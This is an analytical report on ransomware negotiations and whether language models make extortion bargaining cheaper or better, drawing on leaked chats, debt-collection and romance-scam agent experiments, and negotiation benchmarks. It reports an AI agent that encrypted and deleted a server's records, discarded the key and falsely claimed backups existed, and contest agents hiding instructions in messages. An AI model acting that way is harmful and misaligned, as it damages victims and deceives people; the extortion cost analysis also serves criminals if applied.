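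Analysts can study what extorters write because several sets of real chats have become public. In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, and published its internal database. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues analysed 51 negotiations from the database. They kept only the attackers' messages, used software to group them by meaning, had a language model name each group, and checked the names by hand.

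Of the 1,092 messages in the ten largest groups, about 450 concern decryption, including free tests, technical instructions and waits for the tool. About 220 concern the price, and 92 are mainly threats to destroy or publish data. The messages that introduce the demand probably contain threats as well, but much of what a LockBit victim reads resembles customer support. Castaño and colleagues traced the most common sequences of messages and concluded that the attackers follow a recurring playbook. Because the messages follow a pattern, a model could probably reproduce most of them but might add little to what a script already does.

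Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues, in *Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues*, studied both sides of chats with 24 ransomware groups. They had GPT-4o label each message by what it did, such as giving an order or making a commitment, and by the kind of argument it contained. Early messages mostly gave instructions and information, though some also applied pressure. Appeals to fairness became the most common argument in the middle of the talks, when victims pleaded hardship and attackers defended their prices as reasonable. Towards the end, both sides mainly exchanged facts and confirmations.

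Cerutti and colleagues leave to later research which arguments lower the ransom. Victims may appeal to fairness in the middle of a negotiation because it works, or because that is when the two sides discuss money. In two cases in the LockBit chats, the group's administrator offered a free decryption tool, but the victims were a Russian organisation and a Russian speaker, so they did not get the offer by arguing well. Both victims said the tool did not work.

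### Appealing to a chatbot's sympathy

Professional negotiators believe sympathy matters. In IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots*, Grayson North of GuidePoint Security said his team might tell an attacker that the victim is a small company founded by two brothers who don't have a million dollars. The article suggests this appeal would not work on a chatbot. When interviewed in 2025, North had not yet encountered a chatbot in a negotiation, but he thought he would probably ask to speak to a human if he did.

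With their story, the brothers ask for pity and also tell the attacker that the company's limit is low. A chatbot that felt no pity could still respond to the information about the limit if it had authority to lower the price. It might even concede more than a human criminal would, since Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models negotiating with debtors conceded too much compared with human negotiators. If the chatbot has no authority over the price, neither the plea nor the information will help, and it makes sense to ask for a human, as North suggests.

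Negotiators also worry about victims who use AI to write their replies. Moty Cristal of the incident response firm Sygnia argues in Jackson (2025), *Don't Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say*, that a model may miss the attackers' emotions and provoke them, for example by refusing outright to pay. Attackers who feel disrespected may do further damage if they still have access to the network. Hostility can also prevent agreement between machines, since an agent told to be ruthless often failed to reach a deal in a contest that MIT Sloan describes.

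Cristal's warning is reasonable, but his firm sells the service that a chatbot would replace, and he offers no comparison of human and AI replies. Bluntness also seems an unlikely fault, since models usually err towards politeness. A greater danger may be that a model's friendly, cooperative reply suggests the firm using it is willing to pay. A person who reviews the draft before sending it could catch either mistake.

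### Collecting debts and winning trust

Two studies tested how well machines influence people when someone stands to gain from it. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined calls that a large Chinese lender's AI made between 2021 and 2023 to borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI was a scripted system, not a language model. It sorted each borrower's answer into one of seven categories and gave a set reply in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic.

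In a randomised experiment, the AI called half of the borrowers for the first four days of collection, then human callers took over. Humans called the other half throughout. On the first day, borrowers in the AI group repaid 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and by the fourth day the gap had grown to 12 points. It fell to 2 points within five days of the humans taking over, but was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

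Choi and colleagues also compared borrowers just above and below a threshold of 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay on the loan. The AI kept nearly all cases at or below the threshold, while humans took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. A month after the due date, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less. After a year, it was still about 5 points behind.

Promises seem to explain part of the difference. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller. They also seemed less committed to the promises they made to the AI. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were 13 points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to it without promising, compared with 25 points for human callers. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so these figures do not prove that the promises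 caused the payments. Human callers also rang more often, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the shorter gaps between their calls account for less than 2 of the 9 points on the first day.

The other study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), found that an AI agent built more trust than people did. It examined romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone over weeks of messages and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. The researchers asked 22 volunteers to text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

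At the end of the week, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human one. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for reliability, where it could have been due to chance. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, or roughly ten people and four people in a group of 22.

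The study is small, and its comparison has some weaknesses. The human partners had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal jobs, so they had less reason to try hard than a real scammer. Volunteers sent them far fewer messages than they sent the AI. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have preferred. Even so, several volunteers described the AI as an unusually attentive listener. Models may be better at attentive listening in casual conversation, where nobody needs a solution, than they were with Fonseca and colleagues' simulated people in crisis.

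### Why trust and repayment came apart

The simplest explanation is that the two machines were very different. The debt caller could not handle conversations outside its seven categories, and its calls lasted 28 seconds on average. The texting agent had at least an hour and three-quarters with each volunteer and kept summaries of earlier days. It also faced amateurs, whereas the debt caller competed with professionals whose pay depended on what they collected. A current language model with a natural voice might well collect more than the debt caller did.

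Still, some of the gap could remain even with better technology. Borrowers knew they were talking to a machine, but the volunteers did not. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI. People may also feel less shame about refusing a machine. Repaying a loan also costs money, while installing an app takes a minute, so we can't infer from the texting study how many volunteers would have handed over their savings.

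In Gressel and colleagues' interviews with scammers from late 2024 onwards, every insider reported using ChatGPT in daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. But across all 145 interviews, insiders said that skilled people took over when it was time to get the money. They considered that stage too important to automate because it requires reading the victim's emotions and answering resistance as it arises.

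Extortion differs from the situations in both studies. A ransom victim does not have to like the extorter, and the threat to publish is the same whoever types it, so if the victim feels no shame, that should matter less than it does in debt collection. But the human and AI debt callers also warned of similar consequences, such as late fees and a damaged credit record, and borrowers still paid the AI less. A victim who realises that a chatbot is writing might take its deadlines less seriously, or suspect that nobody has read the stolen files.

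The extorter does need the victim to believe that payment will bring a working key or keep the files private. This belief is closer to a judgment of reliability than to emotional trust, and the texting agent's advantage on reliability was uncertain. A victim will probably learn more from a successful test decryption than from a week of friendly messages.

The debt experiment also suggests that an extorter might lose little money by using a poor chatbot, because human callers recovered most of the lost repayments within days of taking over. An extorter could similarly leave the routine messages to a model and take over once the victim starts to discuss a price.

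## The cost of bargaining with many victims

An extorter who expects $160,000 from one firm can justify spending a week of a skilled person's time on the negotiation. With a thousand small victims, an extorter can't spend a week on each, so it may do better to set a fixed price. A model that negotiated cheaply could change which victims are worth bargaining with, and perhaps which are worth attacking at all.

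### When haggling pays

Suppose an extorter demands a fixed $5,000 from each small business it attacks, and 5% of them pay, for an average of $250 per victim. If it haggled instead, it might collect an average of $8,000 from 12% of victims, or $960 per victim. The extra $710 is less than the $1,500 of a person's time that haggling would take, so an extorter who relies on human labour would earn more with the fixed price. Haggling would earn more if a model could do it for $20.

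In general, haggling is worthwhile when

*hH* − *fF* > *c*

where *F* is the fixed price and *f* the share of victims who pay it, *H* is the average haggled price and *h* the share who pay that, and *c* is the average cost of the talks per victim.

All six numbers in the example are assumptions. The extorter would still gain from using the model if the talks cost $200 each. Haggling would also still add $230 per victim if the model were much worse at it than a person and got only 6% of victims to pay $8,000. The result for human labour is less certain, because the example charges $1,500 to every victim and many victims never reply. If only 40% replied, and the others cost the extorter nothing, labour would average $600 per victim and haggling by hand would be profitable too.

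Cheaper negotiation also lowers the smallest ransom worth haggling over. If 5% of victims still pay a fixed price and 12% still pay after haggling, at 1.6 times that price, haggling raises expected revenue per victim by about 14% of the fixed price. When haggling costs $1,500 per victim, it is profitable only if the fixed price is above about $10,600, and at $20 per victim that threshold falls to about $140.

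Now suppose that breaking into each business costs $500. The extorter then loses $250 per victim with a fixed demand and over $1,000 by haggling by hand, but earns $440 by using a model to haggle. It would start attacking businesses it used to leave alone.

Breaking in is also starting to take attackers less effort. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) describes a campaign in which hundreds of AI agents compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GuidePoint Security now expects more losses at organisations that were once too small or obscure to justify a human attacker's time, and it advises insurers and others to revisit risk models that treat attackers' effort as a limit.

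The cases handled by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, show little sign so far of this shift towards small victims. The median victim it dealt with in the second quarter of 2026 had 750 employees, 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). But Coveware's cases would probably miss much of the shift, because a business with six employees is unlikely to hire the company.

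### Who haggles and who pays

Meurs and colleagues start from the same threshold. They expect attackers to post a fixed price when the likely payment is smaller than the cost of negotiating, for instance because the victim has little money or would struggle to buy cryptocurrency. Their 481 attacks are what remained of 525 police reports and 116 company cases after they removed duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals. They found these patterns at each of the six stages:

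1. The attacker opens a negotiation. This was more common when the attacker had copied data, and also when the victim had backups of any kind, working or not.
2. The victim replies. Victims with higher revenue or a response company were more likely to reply, and those with working backups much less likely.
3. The attacker offers a discount. Discounts were more common when a response company took part or the talks lasted longer, and less common when the victim had working backups.
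4. The attacker chooses the size of the discount. High opening demands went with larger discounts. Discounts were smaller for insured victims and those with higher revenue, when the attacker had copied data, and when the attacker belonged to a group that rents its software to other criminals.
5. The victim decides whether to pay. Payment was more common if the victim had negotiated and received a discount, and less common if it had working backups or the talks had lasted longer.
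6. The attacker keeps the bargain or breaks it. Of the 119 victims who paid (24.7%), three never received a key, eight received one that was late or did not fully work, and at least nine faced a further demand.

The link between backups and the attacker's willingness to negotiate is odd, because a victim with backups has less need to pay. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organisations with backups tend to hold more valuable data.

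They also found what they call a pricing paradox. Victims paid more often after a high demand and a discount than after a low fixed demand. Low fixed demands rarely succeeded, especially below €10,000. But attackers chose whom to haggle with, and the victims who reached the discount stage were the ones with money, a reason to reply and often a professional adviser. If an attacker haggled with every victim who now gets a fixed demand, including small businesses, it might do no better than today.

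The 237 transcripts come from a separate public collection covering 23 ransomware groups. Longer conversations brought more discounts, larger ones and more payments:

| Messages exchanged | Negotiations | Received a discount | Median discount | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | None | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 42% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 58% | 44% |
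| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 66% | 45% |

In the police and company files, by contrast, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment. Both results can be true, because messages and days measure different things. A victim that has decided to pay has more to write about, including the test decryption, the transfer and any trouble with the key. In the LockBit chats that Castaño and colleagues analysed, the attackers wrote about twice as many messages about decryption as about price. A victim that is stalling while it restores its systems, or waiting for its lawyers, can take days without writing much. Paying also tends to end the talks, so victims that pay quickly have short negotiations.

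Neither result shows that talking longer causes victims to pay. To test this, researchers would need something that lengthened some negotiations for reasons unrelated to the victim's willingness to pay, as distance from the ports did for the captives in Algiers. Without that, they can't tell whether a model that kept every victim talking would raise the payment rate from 5% to 12%, or raise it at all.

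Differences between groups suggest that larger discounts make victims more likely to pay. LockBit gave an average discount of only 8% in 45 transcripts, and 7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22% to 41%, and about a third of their victims paid. Meurs and colleagues think LockBit's strategy cost it money, but more of LockBit's victims may have given up before anyone could offer them a discount.

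The victim's preparation seems to matter more than anything the attacker writes. Victims with working backups replied and paid less often, while backups that had partly or completely failed were no better than having none. Insurance made no clear difference to whether victims paid. Meurs and colleagues point out that it often covers lost revenue as well as ransoms, so it can also make holding out easier. Victims who used response companies got discounts more often, but the discounts were no larger, and these victims were no more or less likely to pay.

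### Automating the first contact

GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot is the best-known attempt to automate ransom negotiations. There seems to be no public record of how many victims it has dealt with, what they paid or whether it can lower a price. GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* (July 2026) listed stronger ransom negotiations among attackers' uses of AI, but this could mean a model that advises a human negotiator.

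An extorter could use an ordinary script instead of a language model for most of the first few messages. In an Akira chat that Meurs and colleagues reproduce, the group greets the victim, asks whether the person has authority to negotiate, then gives a price and offers to decrypt a few files as proof. Even a script would save labour, because the extorters could see which victims are serious before spending any time on them.

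In the $5,000 example, suppose a chatbot talks to every victim for $20 each and passes the most promising 20% to a person, who costs $1,500 for each victim they take on. The talks cost an average of $320 per victim. If that 20% includes everyone who would have paid, haggling still adds $710 per victim, for a net gain of $390. Full automation would raise the net gain to $690 if the model haggled as well as the person. An extorter who doubts the model is that good might reasonably choose the mixed arrangement.

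Some extorters seem to be short of negotiators. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, relaying a Reuters report, describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. The attackers replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. If a shortage of negotiators caused the delay, a language model could have accepted the payment for them. But this is a single anecdote, and the attackers may have been short of something else, such as someone to prepare the decryption.

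### An automated attack that could not collect

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described what it considers the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a production server, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so paying could not have restored the records. The agent also said the data was backed up, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

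A payment might not have reached the extorter, because the model may have reproduced the documentation's example Bitcoin address from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether the model invented the payment details or the operator controls the wallet.

ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that the operation still needed human involvement. The security company ZeroFox expects that, for now, autonomous agents will produce unreliable attacks and extortion demands that do not work. An agent can do a great deal of damage without being able to offer a remedy in return for a ransom. This is the worst case for the victim, because paying would not help.

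On 20 July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported that the same operator had returned with a purpose-built tool that fixed the missing-key problem by storing the key in a form the operator can recover. The tool had no payment page and could not copy data out of the network. Victims were told to send an email and wait up to 48 hours for instructions. No public evidence suggests that the operator had automated the bargaining.

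### What victims pay now

The latest payment rates differ widely, mainly because each source counts different victims. Coveware's clients paid less often in the second quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) by Veeam, which owns Coveware. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Trent's *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The highest figure, from Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), excludes victims whose data the attackers failed to encrypt.

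| Source | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Coveware's cases, second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |
| Hinton | GuidePoint Security's 29 negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Computing | Chainalysis's estimate for 2025 | 28.8% |
| Trent | Ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 study | 31% |
| Sophos | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% |

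When attackers stole data without encrypting anything, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter.

Typical payments are harder to estimate. The median payment by Coveware's clients rose from $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to $400,000 in the third, while the average fell from about $1.9 million to $1.0 million. A few very large payments, some by law firms to a group called Silent Ransom, had raised the second-quarter average. GuidePoint Security's clients paid an average of $321,000 in the third quarter, but only about six paid. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was lower, at nearly $60,000, perhaps because Chainalysis also traces payments by victims who never hired a specialist.

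Attacks have increased while payment rates have fallen. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025, 8% less than the year before, even though groups claimed 50% more attacks, so revenue per claimed attack fell by nearly 40%. In the third quarter of 2026, GuidePoint Security counted a record 2,760 victims on the websites where groups publish stolen data, 75% more than a year earlier. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar count of 2,830 from Check Point.

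This is roughly what one would expect if cheaper attacks were reaching victims with less reason to pay. But better backups and growing distrust of extorters would also lower the payment rate, and none of these sources separates the victims who bargained with a model from the rest. The figures therefore can't show whether models have made bargaining more profitable.

### What limits the number of bargains

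Extorters were attacking many victims at once before they had language models. The Clop group looks for an unknown flaw in widely used business software and steals from as many of the software's users as it can. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of more than 100 victims paid in Clop's first such campaign, in 2021. By late September 2026, Clop had named about 71 victims of its latest campaign, and GuidePoint Security had not confirmed any payments. Most of the stolen files were engineering documents, which create less legal pressure than customers' personal data, and using a language model to bargain would not have made them more damaging.

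Small victims also have to be able to pay. When most ransomware carried a fixed price, few people paid, partly because they did not know how to buy cryptocurrency. Meurs and colleagues cite a study that traced $16 million in likely ransoms to about 19,750 potential victims, an average of less than $1,000 each. A language model could probably guide more people through a payment. But each payment would leave a record on a public ledger, so an extorter who collected a thousand small ransoms would give investigators far more to trace than one who collected a single large ransom.

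A larger problem for extorters may be that victims no longer believe them. When police raided LockBit in 2024, they found data that the group had promised paying victims it would delete. In June 2026 someone reportedly paid a new group called Icarus to delete data stolen from Klue, a market intelligence company, but a second group turned out to have samples of it. Leaked chats from Silent Ransom later identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

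Cheap models could make this distrust worse by letting inexperienced criminals start bargaining before they have a record of keeping their word. One-person and very small operations made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, but only 6% in the third. DLA Piper notes that inexperienced groups have set unrealistic deadlines and published data early, which gives victims less reason to negotiate with the next newcomer. An established group can still benefit from a model if the group delivers what it sells. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira attacks many mid-sized companies, makes fairly low demands and gets paid more often than average.

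More victims also mean more witnesses. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of Dutch businesses hit by ransomware report it to the police. At that rate, a thousand victims would produce about 400 reports, which might be easier to connect if the extorter used the same model for every conversation. If the model ran on a commercial service, its provider could also notice the similar conversations.

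Victims can automate their side as well, and some may have little choice. The response firm Sygnia reached capacity in October 2026, and other firms have also been turning victims away, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). A small business that can't hire a negotiator might use a model to ask for proof, say it can't afford the demand, and wait. If such models cut the average haggled price in the example from $8,000 to $5,500, and the share who pay from 12% to 5%, haggling would add only $25 per victim, barely enough to cover the extorter's $20.

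Victims could also have their models prolong the conversation with no intention of paying. This would cost a human extorter $1,500 in time per victim but an automated one only $20, so extorters who still bargain themselves would have another reason to delegate to a model.

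## How well language models bargain

A small firm that lets a model negotiate with an extortionist saves money only if the model bargains well. Researchers have run models through more than 200,000 negotiations, nearly all over ordinary purchases, jobs and contracts. Some concluded that models bargain better than business students, others that models cannot distinguish a strong position from a weak one. The studies tested different models and measured them against different standards.

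### Four yardsticks

A test can compare a model with people, with other models, with the theoretical solution of a game, or with what the model's principal would have achieved without it. Suppose the delegate for the firm in the example settles at $160,000. If business students in the same position pay $180,000 on average, the delegate does better than people. If most other models pay $140,000, it does worse than most models. Rubinstein's formula gives a ransom of $213,000 when the firm is the less patient side, so the delegate does much better than the theoretical solution. But if the firm's insurer would have supplied a negotiator who settled at $110,000, using the delegate cost the firm $50,000.

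The firm can learn whether to use the model only by comparing it with the insurer's negotiator, and researchers make that kind of comparison least often. A model's rank in a league table depends on which other models are included. An equilibrium describes the outcome when both sides play well, so a good bargainer should do better than the equilibrium against an opponent who concedes too easily.

Many tests set a model against a copy of itself. The model's share of the gains, averaged over both roles, is then half, however badly it bargains. These tests can show how often talks fail, whether buyers or sellers do better, and how much the two sides gain in total, but not whether the model is a tough opponent.

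When a negotiation covers more than price, the two sides can increase the total value of the deal. A job candidate may care most about location and an employer about the start date, so both can gain if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Negotiation researchers call this creating value, and they call taking a larger share of the total claiming value. A ransom negotiation is mostly about one price, so results on claiming value are more relevant here.

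### Models against people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a model against trained people. It tested GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, the students sold a property to the model, negotiating only the price over at most six rounds of messages. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains in 68 completed deals. In half of these deals, the model had extra scaffolding that tracked what each side wanted and planned every round, but it also beat the students without the scaffolding.

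A delegate that did as well for the firm in the example would pay about $131,000. However, the students were always the sellers, so some of the gap may come from the role. The figures also leave out the roughly 8% of sessions that ended without a deal.

GPT-5 had no such advantage in a hiring negotiation with seven issues. The students had just been coached on that kind of case, and they took 53.8% of the gains across 40 deals, a lead that could be due to chance. They did this exercise as homework, so they may also have had more time to prepare.

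Some models fell short of this standard. On another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students scored 0.874 on a normalised measure of joint gains. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960, while pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800 and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754, both significantly worse than the students. With the scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students. The students are a reasonable stand-in for a manager facing a first ransom demand, but less so for an experienced ransom negotiator.

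Bargainers can also reach similar results in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could profit by selling them to one who valued them at 90. Groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program then played from the same starting positions. The program listed the values each opponent might hold, removed those ruled out by the opponent's acceptances and refusals, and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit.

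With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini achieved 42 to 45% and the Bayesian program 74 to 80%. People mostly proposed swapping about one chip for one. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. The Bayesian program asked for more chips than it offered and was often refused, but it still did best.

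Each group contained only one kind of player, so what one copy gave away in a generous trade went to another copy and did not lower the total. GPT-4o would probably have done much worse against a person who accepted the five chips and offered nothing similar in return.

How well a model bargains also depends on how people treat it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "AI" 2.4 points on average and the "human" 3.3. The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person.

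Players in this game could leave the AI out of an agreement, but an extorter cannot leave out the firm whose files it holds. However, exclusion explained only 29% of the gap, and the rest came from worse terms within agreements. A firm may therefore lose something if the other side realises that a model is writing, even if the model negotiates as well as a person. The size of that loss against a criminal is uncertain, because these players were sharing a windfall and had no reason to be hostile.

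### Warmth, dominance and impasse

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest contest between models, an MIT-led competition held in February 2025. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a table or chair. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

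Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more, but dominant agents lost much of that advantage when they failed to reach a deal.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, give a simple way to separate these effects. When a deal is possible, an agent's average share of the bargaining range is

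average share = agreement rate × average share when there is a deal

Suppose an extorter attacks many firms like the one in the example. A friendly delegate settles with 30% of them and takes 45% of the range each time, for an average gain over resale of about $38,000 per firm. A harsh delegate takes 60% of the range but settles with only 20% of firms, so its average gain is about $34,000. If the victims were too desperate to walk away and the harsh delegate also settled with 30%, its average gain would rise to about $50,000.

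Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, also notes in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. Many ransom victims are in that position, so the competition's results on warmth may not hold for extorters. The results are a better guide for victims, who need the extorter to keep talking and can be polite without offering more money.

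Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. An agent can also be both warm and tough. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as it could.

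In the competition, longer conversations were more likely to end in impasse, perhaps because agents haggling over a chair keep talking when neither will give way. In the ransom transcripts, longer conversations were more likely to end in payment.

Earlier work on how an agent's manner affects its bargaining is now mostly of historical interest. In NegotiationArena, a 2024 test by Bianchi and colleagues, behavioural cues raised an agent's payoff by up to 20%, according to *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). NegotiationArena covered only four models, all now old, while the MIT-led competition compared hundreds of sets of instructions. Some agents in the competition also did well by hiding instructions in their messages, which is more relevant to a delegate's loyalty than to its skill.

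### Models against theory

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison with theory, based on 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over how many units the buyer takes and what it pays in total. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which costs $2,400 to make and brings in about $4,560 in expected sales, so the bargaining range is about $2,160 wide.

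A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low. The theoretical benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, accounts for this. In it, each side does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs consistently after each offer. The benchmark predicts agreement after an average of 1.25 rounds.

The models almost always reached a deal, and the main results came from negotiations between two copies of the same model:

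| Models | Average rounds | Share of possible gains | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The shares do not include losses from delay. When Liang and Xu discounted each extra round, the models realised only 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in equilibrium. But some of their discount factors were as low as 0.4 per round, a very steep discount for an exchange that takes seconds, and they treat the calculation as a stress test. Two extra rounds would make little difference to the firm in the example unless a director had to approve each offer.

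The division of the gains is more relevant to extortion. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but buyers played by the models got 40%. When the seller was much less patient, theory predicted 91% for the buyer, and the models got 71%. Patience still mattered, but the models split the gains more evenly than theory predicted. In the example, a firm that got 13% of the range would pay about $264,000, and one that got 40% would pay about $187,000. An extorter in a strong position might therefore do better not to let two such models settle the price.

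Liang and Xu also suggest that a principal can choose how patient its delegate is, however much the principal loses by waiting. A firm that loses 10% a week could tell its delegate to bargain as if it lost 1%. In the experiment, though, both agents knew both discount factors. An extorter cannot read the delegate's instructions, so the firm would benefit less from pretending to be patient than these results imply.

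The same study also shows that different measures of bargaining skill can give conflicting results. When Gemini 3 Pro bargained against itself, buyer and seller split the gains almost evenly, but when it bought from the other two companies' best models, it took 67%. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% from Qwen3-Max sellers. That is weak evidence of skilled buying, because Qwen3-Max was also the weakest seller against the other companies' models, keeping only 27%.

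When both models came from the same company, the stronger one usually did better. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu also cite Project Deal, a demonstration in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' real belongings and the more capable agents got better prices. A victim who relies on a small, cheap model against an extorter with a strong one may be at a disadvantage, though a stronger model from one company does not always beat a weaker one from another.

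### Which weaknesses remain

The harshest verdict on models comes from Shah and colleagues, who tested four small OpenAI models on the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model bargained against itself 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with earlier data on people. These are the median prices when the two sides exchanged ordinary messages:

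| Bargainers | Median price | Seller's share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

A buyer that gets the house for $225,000 has done as well as it possibly can, though Shah and colleagues criticise the models' buyers for fixing on that price. The sellers bargained badly, and several of them revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

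To study concessions, the researchers fitted each side's offers to a curve,

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

where *y* is the offer in round *x*. The curve is flat at first, moves quickly and then flattens again. The number *d* is the offer at the centre of the curve, *b* is half the distance the side would move in total, *a* sets how sudden the movement is, and *c* helps to set when it happens. The period of fast concession lasts about 1.32 / |*a*| rounds, so in a negotiation of *T* rounds the researchers measure rigidity as

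1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*)

If *a* is 1 and the talks last six rounds, this score is 0.78, and the side makes most of its concessions in a short burst and barely moves otherwise. If *a* is 0.25, the score is 0.12, and the side concedes steadily throughout. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini buyers 0.008. However, the negotiations lasted only about five or six turns, which is very little data for a curve with four adjustable numbers, so the prices are stronger evidence.

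The models were also rigid in that they hardly responded to bargaining power. The researchers gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives and more or less time. With full details of the house and market, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. An extorter's delegate with this fault would fail to use its leverage over the victim.

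Shah and colleagues tested only four small models from one company, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that bargaining does not improve with better models. Later tests suggest that some of these faults have become less common. The best models in Liang and Xu's study made no loss-making deals when they bargained against copies of themselves, whereas GPT-4o-mini made them in 36% of negotiations. In *PieArena*, GPT-4.1 did its arithmetic correctly only 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so every time.

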